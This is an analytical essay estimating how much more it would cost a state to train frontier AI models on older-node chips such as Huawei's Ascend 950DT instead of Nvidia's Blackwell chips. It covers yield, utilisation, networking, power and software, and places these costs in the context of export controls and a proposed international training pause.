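# What extra cost a state would accept to train frontier AI on inferior chips

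## Frontier training, older chips and the question of cost

Training advanced AI models requires very large computations on specialised chips. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands design and make the best chips and the machines that produce them, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A state without the best chips can still train AI on weaker ones, but the same work costs more. That extra cost matters for export policy today. It would matter more if a group of countries agreed to pause the training of the most capable models, because a state outside the agreement (a holdout state) could keep training on whatever chips it could make or buy.

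### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day. Developers train one by running text and other data through a very large program and repeatedly adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, called FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Totals like this usually cover the final training run, which produces the model, and leave out most of the earlier experiments done on the same kind of chip.

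No single chip could finish a frontier training run in useful time. Nvidia's H100 began shipping in 2022, and analysts still use it as a unit of account, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" by theoretical computing power. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If chips do useful work at 40 per cent of their peak, an illustrative run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) would take one H100 about 8,000 years, and finishing it in ninety days would take about 32,500 H100s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, also says that frontier training requires tens of thousands of chips. Using chips half as fast as the H100 would double the number needed, along with the racks, cabling and parts that can fail.

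The chips also have to work together. Each holds a slice of the model or of the data and cannot continue until it has results from the others, so a slow connection or a dead processor leaves thousands waiting. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical power that does useful training work. In the example, it is 40 per cent after these losses. Delivered compute is the work a developer gets after idle time, failures and restarts.

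Software considerably affects utilisation. Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) that Nvidia has refined its programming tools for more than fifteen years, while developers often describe Huawei's as bug-prone and poorly documented. They add that the training runs Huawei had publicly disclosed on its own Ascend chips used only several thousand chips at a time.

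### What makes a chip "older"

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number is now more a label than a measurement, but newer nodes do fit more transistors into the same area. According to Epoch AI, the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chip fits 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million.

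Much of that gap comes from lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and print the finest features in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and they cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, which is too coarse to print those features in one pass. A factory can still print them by exposing the same layer two, three or four times with different patterns, which is called multi-patterning. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical ones need multiple exposures. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese factories therefore use one and a half to two times as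 many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does. Each extra exposure also risks a defect, which lowers the yield, the fraction of chips on the wafer that work.

Memory also limits these chips, because a processor sits idle when it computes faster than data can reach it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. According to Epoch AI, Chinese HBM is two generations behind the frontier. Huawei now makes one version of its newest chip with memory that is probably the ordinary, slower kind. It designed that version for the stage in which a trained model reads a prompt, where slow memory matters least.

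An older-node chip here means an AI chip made without EUV, on a process of about 5 to 7 nm or older. Such a chip may still be useful for frontier training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI examined the five chip designs, from Nvidia's V100 onward, that developers had apparently stopped using for the largest models. It defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by roughly three to four years, so they fall near the end of that working life but not past it. However, five designs is a small sample, and a developer still training on a four-year-old chip has probably already paid for it, while a state would have to buy the equivalent chip new.

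### How a state comes to depend on older chips

China is partly in this position now. Under US pressure, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the US added controls on HBM at the end of 2024. But the controls have gaps, some deliberate. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that a rule of January 2026 allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites the same think tank's estimate that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

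Washington has since moved to restrict renting. Under a rule in force from 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the receiving data centre, anywhere in the world, will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold given in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few for a frontier training run. Even so, China's present behaviour reflects a scarcity of better chips, and is weaker evidence of what it would do if it could get none.

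A pause would come closer to that. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt under which no one may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP and export controls cover both AI chips and the inputs for making them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets out a similar scheme in which inspectors track every new chip from the factory onward, and the parties refuse by default to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Such controls depend on there being few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one company.

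Countries acting together in this way form a chip coalition, and its membership affects which state might hold out and what premium that state would face. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China, so the holdout would be some other state, almost certainly with a much weaker chip industry. If China declined to join a pause, it would be the important holdout, because it has the largest chip industry outside the countries that control advanced chipmaking. Any other holdout would probably face a higher premium, if it could get chips at all.

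The coalition may not stay united. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions and end the servicing of DUV machines already in China, as the Dutch technology site IO+ reported in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A pause might bring the allies into line, since the stakes would look different. If it didn't, the holdout's chips would be better and cheaper than the coalition intended.

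### The cost premium

The cost premium, m, is the cost of a unit of delivered compute on older-node chips divided by its cost on the best chips. At m = 3, a job that costs $1 billion on the best chips costs $3 billion on the older ones, so the state pays $2 billion extra. In general, the state pays (m − 1) × C extra for a job that costs C on the best chips.

The word "delivered" matters because chips run below their theoretical speed. Suppose an older chip sells for half the price of the best one and has a quarter of its theoretical speed. On paper, each operation costs twice as much. If the older chip runs at 30 per cent utilisation and the best one at 40 per cent, the premium rises to about 2.7, before counting the extra electricity and buildings. Manufacturing costs can mislead in the same way. The American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50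 per cent more than TSMC's, but this covers only manufacturing, and m could be much larger.

Because m is a ratio, it can also rise when the holdout's own costs have not changed. If Nvidia halves the cost of computing on its newest chip, m doubles, but a given run on older chips costs the same as before. A higher m hurts a country racing Nvidia's customers. A holdout under a pause has less reason to care about it, since its rivals have stopped training larger models. It needs to know the absolute cost of training the model it wants.

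### Will not pay, cannot pay, cannot buy

Inferior chips could stop a state from training a frontier model in three ways. Its government might decide that the model is not worth the cost. It might badly want the model but not have the money. Or it might have both the will and the money, but nobody can make it enough chips.

A state that is unwilling to pay, one that is unable to pay and one that cannot get enough chips look much the same from outside, because none of them produces a frontier model. But each case calls for quite different evidence. Willingness shows in what China now pays to use domestic chips and in what other states paid when someone refused to sell them the better product. Ability to pay is mostly a matter of comparing the bill with budgets. Supply has to be measured by counting lithography machines, wafers and memory stacks, however large the defence budget.

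Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. They attribute this chiefly to China's inability to make enough chips of its own. If they are right, the figure shows little about how much extra cost anyone would have accepted to train on inferior chips.

A state can pay to build factories, so a shortage this year may become a cost in five years. This also means that m may vary with the number of chips a state needs. A state might get its first few thousand chips at m = 3 but have to wait for a new production line and new machines to get the next hundred thousand. A premium calculated from today's chip prices applies only to the quantity on sale today.

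### Companies and governments

Much of the evidence on willingness to accept extra cost comes from companies, whose decision is simpler than a state's because they compare prices. If Nvidia's chip does the same training for a third of the money, a firm buys it when it can, and if neither chip leaves a profit, the firm trains a smaller model. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips because they cost less for the same training, and to train on domestic ones "with a cost penalty" when Western ones are hard to get.

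A government can count benefits that a company would not, such as military advantage or freedom from a supplier who may cut it off. These benefits already play some part in the production of these chips. The American Enterprise Institute argues that making advanced chips on DUV machines would be unsound business for TSMC or Samsung, yet SMIC and Huawei have absorbed the cost. Blablová and Rahman point out that SMIC's low yields make its chips hard to sustain without state support. A Chinese laboratory's refusal to use an Ascend chip is therefore weak evidence that Beijing would refuse it too. The refusal is some evidence of what Beijing would have to spend, because a government that wants private firms to use the worse chip has to order them to or compensate them.

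### The claim

The view that cost will not stop a determined state has a clear advocate in Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois. "Advanced AI chips simply reduce the cost of AI," writes Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*. Better software, cheaper engineering and energy, and good packaging can bring the cost down in other ways, he argues, and China will absorb what remains, above all for military and strategic uses. Set out as an argument about any such state, with numbers, the claim has three premises:

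1. The premium is about two- to fivefold.
2. The resulting bill is small beside what states already spend.
3. States have paid premiums of this kind before.

Therefore cost will not deter a state that thinks AI decisive.

The first two premises concern whether a state can pay, and the third concerns whether it will. None of them addresses whether there are enough chips to buy, so the state could fail to train its model even if all three are true. The second premise also depends on which costs are counted. A single training run costs far less than a national programme with its own factories, so a comparison that makes the run look affordable may not hold for the programme.

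Blablová and Rahman conclude that higher costs will leave China at a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI for at least the rest of the decade. This is compatible with the previous position, though it sounds like the opposite, because a state can keep paying three times the price even if the extra cost makes it fall behind.

The argument's weak point may be the word "decisive". If a state that thinks AI decisive simply means one that would pay any price, the conclusion is true by definition and gives no information about China or any other state. The claim has content only if there is some sum that even a strongly motivated government would refuse to pay, and some evidence besides its speeches of how large that sum is.

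## How a weaker chip becomes a cost premium

A first estimate of the cost premium multiplies three ratios:

m = (older chip's price ÷ best chip's price) × (best chip's peak speed ÷ older chip's peak speed) × (best chip's utilisation ÷ older chip's utilisation)

The price ratio is normally below 1, because a weaker chip sells for less. The speed and utilisation ratios are normally above 1, and the utilisation figures have to allow for failures and restarts. For the half-price chip in the earlier example, the product is 0.5 × 4 × 1.33, or about 2.7.

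The formula covers only the chips. A state also pays for networking, electricity and engineers, and older chips carry a different penalty on each. The overall premium is the average of these penalties, weighted by each item's share of the total cost when using the best chips, so a large penalty on a small item adds little to the total.

### Density, exposures and yield

A factory pays for the whole wafer whether or not the chips on it work, so the cost of each working transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of transistors on its working chips. SMIC's repeated exposures make each wafer more expensive and ruin more chips, and the wafer holds only about half as many transistors as one from TSMC's newest processes. If SMIC's wafers cost the same as TSMC's but the share of chips that worked were half as large, each working transistor would cost four times as much.

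Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer. Defects land roughly at random, so a large die is more likely to have one. With D defects per square millimetre and a die of area A, the share of good dies is about e^(−DA). Epoch AI assumes that a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip yields 70 per cent, and calculates that an 800 mm² die with the same defect density would yield 12 per cent. On the same assumption, a 665 mm² die would yield about 18 per cent and a 400 mm² die about 35 per cent.

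This probably explains why Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The previous chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm², many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm². At the yields above, the smaller size roughly doubles the working silicon Huawei gets from each wafer, but each chip contains less silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two dies close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm², so they have twice the silicon of an Ascend 950 even before accounting for density and design.

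Huawei could put more dies into each package. Its roadmap depends on this, because the company projects a fourfold gain in speed by 2028, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's manufacturing process to become only 20 per cent denser. But a bigger package has more parts that can go wrong in assembly, and each failure wastes more good silicon and memory.

### Price and peak speed

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, with the Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory. The B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has a peak speed of 13.5 PFLOPS, where one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second. The 950DT reaches 2 PFLOPS. Both speeds are for FP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits, which makes arithmetic fast but imprecise. The 950DT has no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumes $20,000. Multiplying the price ratio of 0.5 by the speed ratio of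 6.75 gives an m of about 3.4, before any difference in utilisation.

The result is very different for memory bandwidth. The B300 moves 8 terabytes a second to and from its memory and the 950DT moves 4, so at half the B300's price, the 950DT offers the same bandwidth per dollar. For a job that depends entirely on memory bandwidth, m would be about 1.

Training depends more on arithmetic, though often not in FP4. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, reports that DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which uses eight bits per number. The 950DT does about 1 PFLOPS in FP8. Cunningham estimates that it takes 4.5 to 5.1 Ascend 950s to match one Blackwell chip when both use the same format. If each Ascend is half the price of a Blackwell chip, m is about 2.3 to 2.6. The premium is lower than in FP4 because Nvidia's chip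 gains more from the smaller format. Going from eight bits to four doubles the Ascend's speed but, by these figures, nearly triples the B300's.

*Huawei Ascend 950DT* (2026), from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, gives a slightly wider gap, with the chip at 17 per cent of the peak FP8 speed of Nvidia's GB200, another Blackwell product. That implies a ratio of 5.9, and m would be 2.9 if a GB200 costs the same as a B300.

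In a leaked talk to investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave a rougher figure, describing 16,000 Huawei chips as equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia ones. At half the price per chip, that four-to-one ratio gives m = 2. Cunningham considers Liang's ratio reasonable for running a finished model (inference), but not for training a frontier model from scratch.

### Delivered training speed

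Peak speed doesn't account for the time chips lose to waiting and breakdowns, and a larger cluster of weaker chips loses more time this way. Cunningham estimates that a GB300, the B300 in Nvidia's rack systems, delivers eight to ten times the training throughput of an Ascend 910C or 950DT. At half the GB300's price, either Ascend chip would give an m of about 4 to 5, counting only the chips.

In the same analysis, Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 50,000 chips, it would last about 49 days on 950DTs and about five on GB300s. Dividing the work by the number of chips and seconds gives 0.11 PFLOPS of useful training from each 950DT and 1.1 from each GB300. That is about 11 per cent of the 950DT's FP8 peak, but 22 to 25 per cent of the GB300's. The GB300 is therefore about ten times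 faster in training because its peak speed is about five times higher and its utilisation about twice as high.

The factor of two is the less certain one. Cunningham bases the Ascend's utilisation while running, 30 per cent, on Huawei's own account of a training run on about 6,000 chips, and assumes that a large cluster makes progress for 40 to 75 per cent of the elapsed time. Varying the utilisation and the lost time gives a range of 33 to 146 days for the Kimi-sized run. If the Nvidia cluster still took five days, m would be between 3.3 and almost 15. But the five days is a theoretical figure, and a real Nvidia cluster would probably take longer, which would lower the premium.

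The eight-to-ten range is also hard to check against experience, because the clusters it describes hardly exist yet. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in late 2026 that the company was still testing the 950DT systems it intends for training and expected to ship them in volume around the turn of the year, according to World Journal's *華為新AI晶片訂單爆發 交貨恐要等1年*.

Evidence from inference is more solid and more favourable to Huawei. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on 950DTs, along with about two hours of data from live use. World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰950DT上毛利率達80%* reports that a 950DT generated text at about 42 per cent of the speed of a Blackwell chip, while TecnoAndroid puts it at about 30 per cent when both chips respond equally fast to each user. Text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so its speed is a poor guide to training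 speed. Reading a prompt is a closer comparison because, like training, it is heavy on arithmetic. The 950DT read 26,030 tokens (pieces of text) a second and the Blackwell chip 77,740, only about three times as many.

The Ascend has 17 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's chip but did a third as much work, so it must have used a larger share of its theoretical power. Its hardware therefore doesn't seem to limit it to low utilisation. But small groups of chips can process prompts independently, whereas a training run requires the whole cluster to work together, and TecnoAndroid cautions that the gap remains in training new models.

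The premium therefore varies a lot with the job, even at a fixed price:

| Job or measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Blackwell chip | m at half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 1.0 |
| Generating text | 2.4–3.3 | 1.2–1.7 |
| Reading prompts | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Peak arithmetic, FP8 | 4.5–5.9 | 2.3–2.9 |
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | 6.75 | 3.4 |
| Training, Cunningham's model | 8–10 | 4–5 |

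The text-generation figures matter for training too. After the main run, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning, having it attempt many tasks and rewarding the good attempts. Cunningham notes that this work is mostly text generation. If it made up half of a project's bill on Nvidia chips, with m at 1.5 for that half and 4.5 for the rest, the premium on the whole project would be 3.

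### Networking and electricity

Nvidia might sell China the B30A, a weaker relative of the B300. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak processing power and memory bandwidth. Since Nvidia makes both chips and they run the same software, this premium is close to the minimum for using a larger number of weaker chips.

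Huawei has to connect many more chips than Nvidia. Nvidia links 72 chips inside one rack with copper cable. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks, with optical connections between them. Each Huawei chip in that system can send 0.4 terabytes a second, compared with 0.9 for Nvidia's Blackwell chip. A new Huawei system connects up to 8,192 chips, but it can't give every pair a full-speed path, so performance depends on where in the network the work runs. Epoch AI points out that networks this large need more switches, ports and optical parts, which use power and floor space and fail more often than a single rack does.

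Eight to ten Ascends do the work of one GB300, so any per-chip cost counts eight to ten times for the Ascend. If each chip of either make needed $10,000 of networking and server equipment, for example, the premium would rise from 4–5 to 4.8–6.

Electricity has less effect on the cost premium. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300 but generates tokens about a third as fast, so it must draw about a third of the power. In training, the GB300 does eight to ten times as much work, so the 950DT would use roughly 2.4 to 3.4 times the energy for the same result, if each chip draws about as much power as it does in inference.

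Cunningham puts a fleet of 16,000 910Cs at about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the system. Epoch AI gives about 1 kilowatt for a single AI chip at full load. If a GB300 draws 2 kilowatts including its share of networking and cooling, the 910C needs about six to seven times as much energy as a GB300 for the same training.

If the chips run for four years and electricity costs 8 US cents a kilowatt-hour, a GB300 uses about $5,600 of electricity, or 12 per cent of its combined cost of purchase and power. Including electricity lowers the premium slightly, to between 3.8 and 4.8, because the 950DT's energy penalty is smaller than its chip penalty. The premium would be 4.1 to 5.2 if the state running Ascends paid twice as much for power as Nvidia's customers, and 3.5 to 4.4 if its power were free. China's electricity price therefore has very little effect on the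 premium, although a cluster of Ascends still needs a much larger power supply.

### Software

Developers have written most of their training code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, cannot run that code directly. James Wang, who develops AI models at a research institute in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post in August 2026 that moving his team's existing work to Huawei's Ascend chips would take at least 50 per cent more time and money, according to VTC News' *Chip nội địa phát triển*.

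If all of that 50 per cent came on top of the slower training, m would rise from 4–5 to 6–7.5. But this would count part of the loss twice, since badly adapted code is one reason Ascends run at low utilisation. Wang was also describing one team's cost of switching, much of which does not recur.

A Beijing engineer quoted in the same account estimated that training an open model such as DeepSeek's on Ascend might take two or three engineers an extra month, while a new design such as Kimi K3 might need about ten engineers for more than six months. Even if each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the larger job comes to about $2.5 million, which is negligible in a billion-dollar project. The half-year delay and the chance that the run fails anyway are more serious.

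Training runs on weaker chips can fail. Chinese authorities reportedly persuaded DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* says the company returned to Nvidia after encountering unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers, but they still could not complete a run. If only half of a developer's attempts succeed and each failure wastes a full run, the expected cost of a finished model doubles, which raises a premium of 4.5 to 9. In practice the increase is usually smaller, because developers save their progress and can abandon a bad run early.

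A more recent run reportedly went better. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips without ever having to return to an earlier saved state. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B. Its success shows that such a run is possible, but Meituan hasn't published the run's actual length or the utilisation it achieved, so we can't tell what premium the company paid.

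Software penalties also shrink as developers gain experience. DeepSeek made a 950DT generate text 2.75 times as fast by rewriting its inference software. Other companies can now reuse its published code, and a government could spread the cost of similar work on training software across every laboratory in the country.

### Price and manufacturing cost

These premiums all compare what a buyer pays, and Nvidia's price includes a large profit. Comparing manufacturing costs would make the Ascend look considerably worse. If, for illustration, Nvidia spends $10,000 to make a B300 and Huawei spends $15,000 to make a 950DT, the premium in manufacturing cost for the same training would be 12 to 15, not 4 to 5.

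For a state that cannot buy Nvidia chips, the relevant comparison is with Nvidia's selling price rather than its manufacturing cost, because the state would have to pay that price if the controls disappeared. A government that owned its chip company could count its own chips at cost. In the example, it would pay $15,000 for an Ascend instead of $40,000 for a B300, and m would be 3 to 3.75. Nvidia's profit margin therefore makes the premium for substitutes smaller. It also gives Nvidia room to cut its price, which would make the premium larger if sales to the state were allowed.

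A much higher estimate than two- to fivefold comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In CSET's *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann concluded that using older AI chips raises overall costs at least tenfold. Surprisingly, this had almost nothing to do with the cost of making them. Their model, whose figures appear in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, estimated what a chip manufacturer would charge for the same large processor on different nodes:

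| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

The same circuit takes up more area on an older node, so fewer chips fit on a wafer. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 12 chips per wafer at 16 nm, 40 at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm. The extra chips on a newer wafer roughly offset its higher price. Going back from 5 nm to 7 nm saved a few dollars per chip, while going back to 16 nm cost about 40 per cent more per chip.

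The tenfold penalty came mainly from electricity, since older transistors use more of it for each operation. Electricity could make up most of the cost because the 2020 model priced the chip at what the factory would charge for it. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt for three years uses about $2,100 of electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is about nine times a factory price of $238, but only 5 per cent of the $40,000 a buyer might now pay. Wasted power therefore raises the total cost by a smaller proportion than it did in the 2020 model.

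CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020) also draws the line between old and new chips differently, counting every chip at 16 nm or below as state of the art. The Ascend 950 would count as advanced under that definition. The paper's figure of at least a tenfold advantage over a three-year life is therefore a guide to the position of a holdout state whose best factories worked at 28 nm or older, not to China's.

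CSET based its 7 nm price on TSMC's efficiency, but SMIC's costs are higher. Costs have also risen at the leading edge. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, attributes the growth in spending on chipmaking equipment mainly to the number of tools that each new node requires. This spending raises what Nvidia's suppliers have to charge, which partly offsets SMIC's disadvantage.

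### When two- to fivefold holds

For training on 5 to 7 nm chips, a premium of two to five is reasonable, but slightly higher chip prices could push it above five. With a training gap of eight to ten, the premium m stays at or below five only if an Ascend costs no more than $20,000 to $25,000, and Epoch AI's assumed price is at that limit. At $30,000 the premium would be 6 to 7.5. Prices could plausibly rise toward that level, since World Journal reports that some recent buyers face a wait of about a year. A favoured buyer might pay less, and a Deutsche Bank analyst suggests that DeepSeek already gets its Ascends more cheaply than its competitors do.

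Better utilisation would help more than a modest discount. Huawei claims to have raised it by a factor of 1.5 but gives no starting point. If a gain of that size came on top of the 30 per cent in Cunningham's model, m would fall to between 2.7 and 3.3. Matching Nvidia's utilisation would bring m to about 2.3 to 2.9, which is the premium on peak FP8 speed. To bring the premium for training below two, a state would also need cheaper chips.

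The premium will grow over time, however, if the state's chips do not improve. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. If a state kept buying the same older chip at the same price, a premium of 4.5 would grow to 6.7 after one year and 10 after two. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. That would more than keep pace if it could hold its prices steady, but the larger packages it needs will probably cost more.

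Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves from Blackwell to its Rubin generation. If a Rubin chip cost $40,000 and an Ascend $20,000, the premium m would be almost 9 on peak speed alone. Nvidia will probably charge more than $40,000 for a much faster chip. At about $70,000, m would be 5, and at about $104,000 it would be 3.4, the same as today. These figures use FP4 speeds, which overstate Nvidia's advantage for a developer training in FP8, but they leave out the Ascend's lower utilisation, which would roughly double the premium.

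## What the premium adds to a run, a cluster and a national programme

At the same premium, a state's bill could be a few billion dollars or a few trillion, depending on what it wants to match. If it wants one frontier model, it has to pay for one final training run. If it wants to keep training new models, it needs a large permanent cluster. To keep up with a leading AI company, it would have to match that company's yearly spending on compute. To keep up with the American industry as a whole, it would have to match what the biggest builders of data centres spend. In billions of dollars, these targets cost:

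| Target | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one final run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| A one-gigawatt cluster | 32 | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| A leading laboratory's compute for a year | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Capital spending of the four largest US cloud companies for a year | 730 | 1,460 | 2,190 | 3,650 |

The cluster price is based on OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its construction and IT equipment at $32 billion, for a site that its builder plans to expand to 1.2 gigawatts.

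OpenAI, which is also the example for a laboratory's spending, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent much less in the first half of 2026, but its costs are growing quickly. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, falls due in the year to September 2027.

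The $730 billion is the middle of the range that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gave investors for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their October plans to $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. A state that set out in January to match them would have needed about $90 billion more by October, before any premium. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that adding SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion.

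The run and the cluster are single purchases, while the other two targets are costs that recur every year. Much of the yearly spending has little to do with training, because the four companies run ordinary cloud services and Amazon's total includes warehouses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its users. If the split is the same in 2026, a state that wanted only the research half would need to match $25 billion a year, which would cost $125 billion at m = 5. The premium on serving users is lower, so with m at 4.5 for research and 1.5 for serving, matching the whole $50 billion budget would cost $150 billion.

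The table multiplies the whole price of the cluster by m, although part of that price is for buildings and power equipment. These would cost more too, since older chips do less work per gigawatt than the best ones. If each Nvidia GB300 draws 2 kilowatts, a gigawatt runs about 500,000 of them. Matching their training work would take four to five million Huawei Ascend 950DTs and, from the earlier energy figures, about 2.4 to 3.4 gigawatts. If computing equipment accounts for 70 per cent of the $32 billion and costs five times as much, while everything else costs three times as much, the cluster would cost about $141 billion, not much less than the $160 billion in the table.

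### Working out the run

The cost of a training run depends on its size, the speed of the chips in training, the time allowed and the price of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. Developers of the closed models of 2026 keep such details secret, and there appears to be no public estimate for those models, so some of their runs may have been larger.

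For the speed, we can scale up the run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Cunningham modelled. At 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and five on as many GB300s, it takes 2.45 million chip-days on the Ascends and 250,000 on the GB300s. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 20.8 times as large, so it needs about 51 million Ascend chip-days or 5.2 million GB300 chip-days. If the state allows 180 days, the chips cost:

- **Ascend 950DT:** 51 million ÷ 180 ≈ 280,000 chips, at $20,000 each ≈ $5.7 billion
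- **GB300:** 5.2 million ÷ 180 ≈ 29,000 chips, at $40,000 each ≈ $1.2 billion

The older chips therefore cost about $4.5 billion more, and m is 4.9. Both figures are calculated from purchase prices. They depend on an assumed price for the Ascend and on the state being able to find 280,000 of them to buy.

The cost depends heavily on how well a big Ascend cluster works. Cunningham's range for the smaller run is 33 to 146 days. If that run takes 33 days, the large run would need about 190,000 Ascends, costing $3.8 billion. If it takes 146 days, the large run would need about 845,000, costing $17 billion.

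The network that links the chips adds to the cost of both clusters. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adds 23 per cent to the cost of the other hardware to cover it. Adding the same percentage to the cost of the chips alone would raise the totals to $7 billion and $1.4 billion, though the Ascend cluster would probably need proportionately more because it connects ten times as many chips. The Ascend cluster would also need about 190 megawatts of power, compared with about 58 for the GB300s, if an Ascend draws a third as much as a GB300.

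A state could spend less by training for 360 days instead of 180. It would then need half as many chips, and the Ascends would cost $2.8 billion. However, the chips would have more time to fail, and the model's design would have more time to go out of date.

A state could also train a smaller model. Some Western commentators have called Kimi K3 frontier-class, although training it probably took only about a twentieth of the compute used for Grok 4. K3 uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the computation required. A run of this size would need about 27,000 Ascends for 90 days, with the chips costing roughly $540 million. The estimate is rough because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham used the figure for Meituan's LongCat instead.

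Trying to match the newest American models could make the run far more expensive. Epoch AI says the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, a comparable run a year later would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the same chip prices and over the same 180 days, it would need $28 billion of Ascends or $5.8 billion of GB300s.

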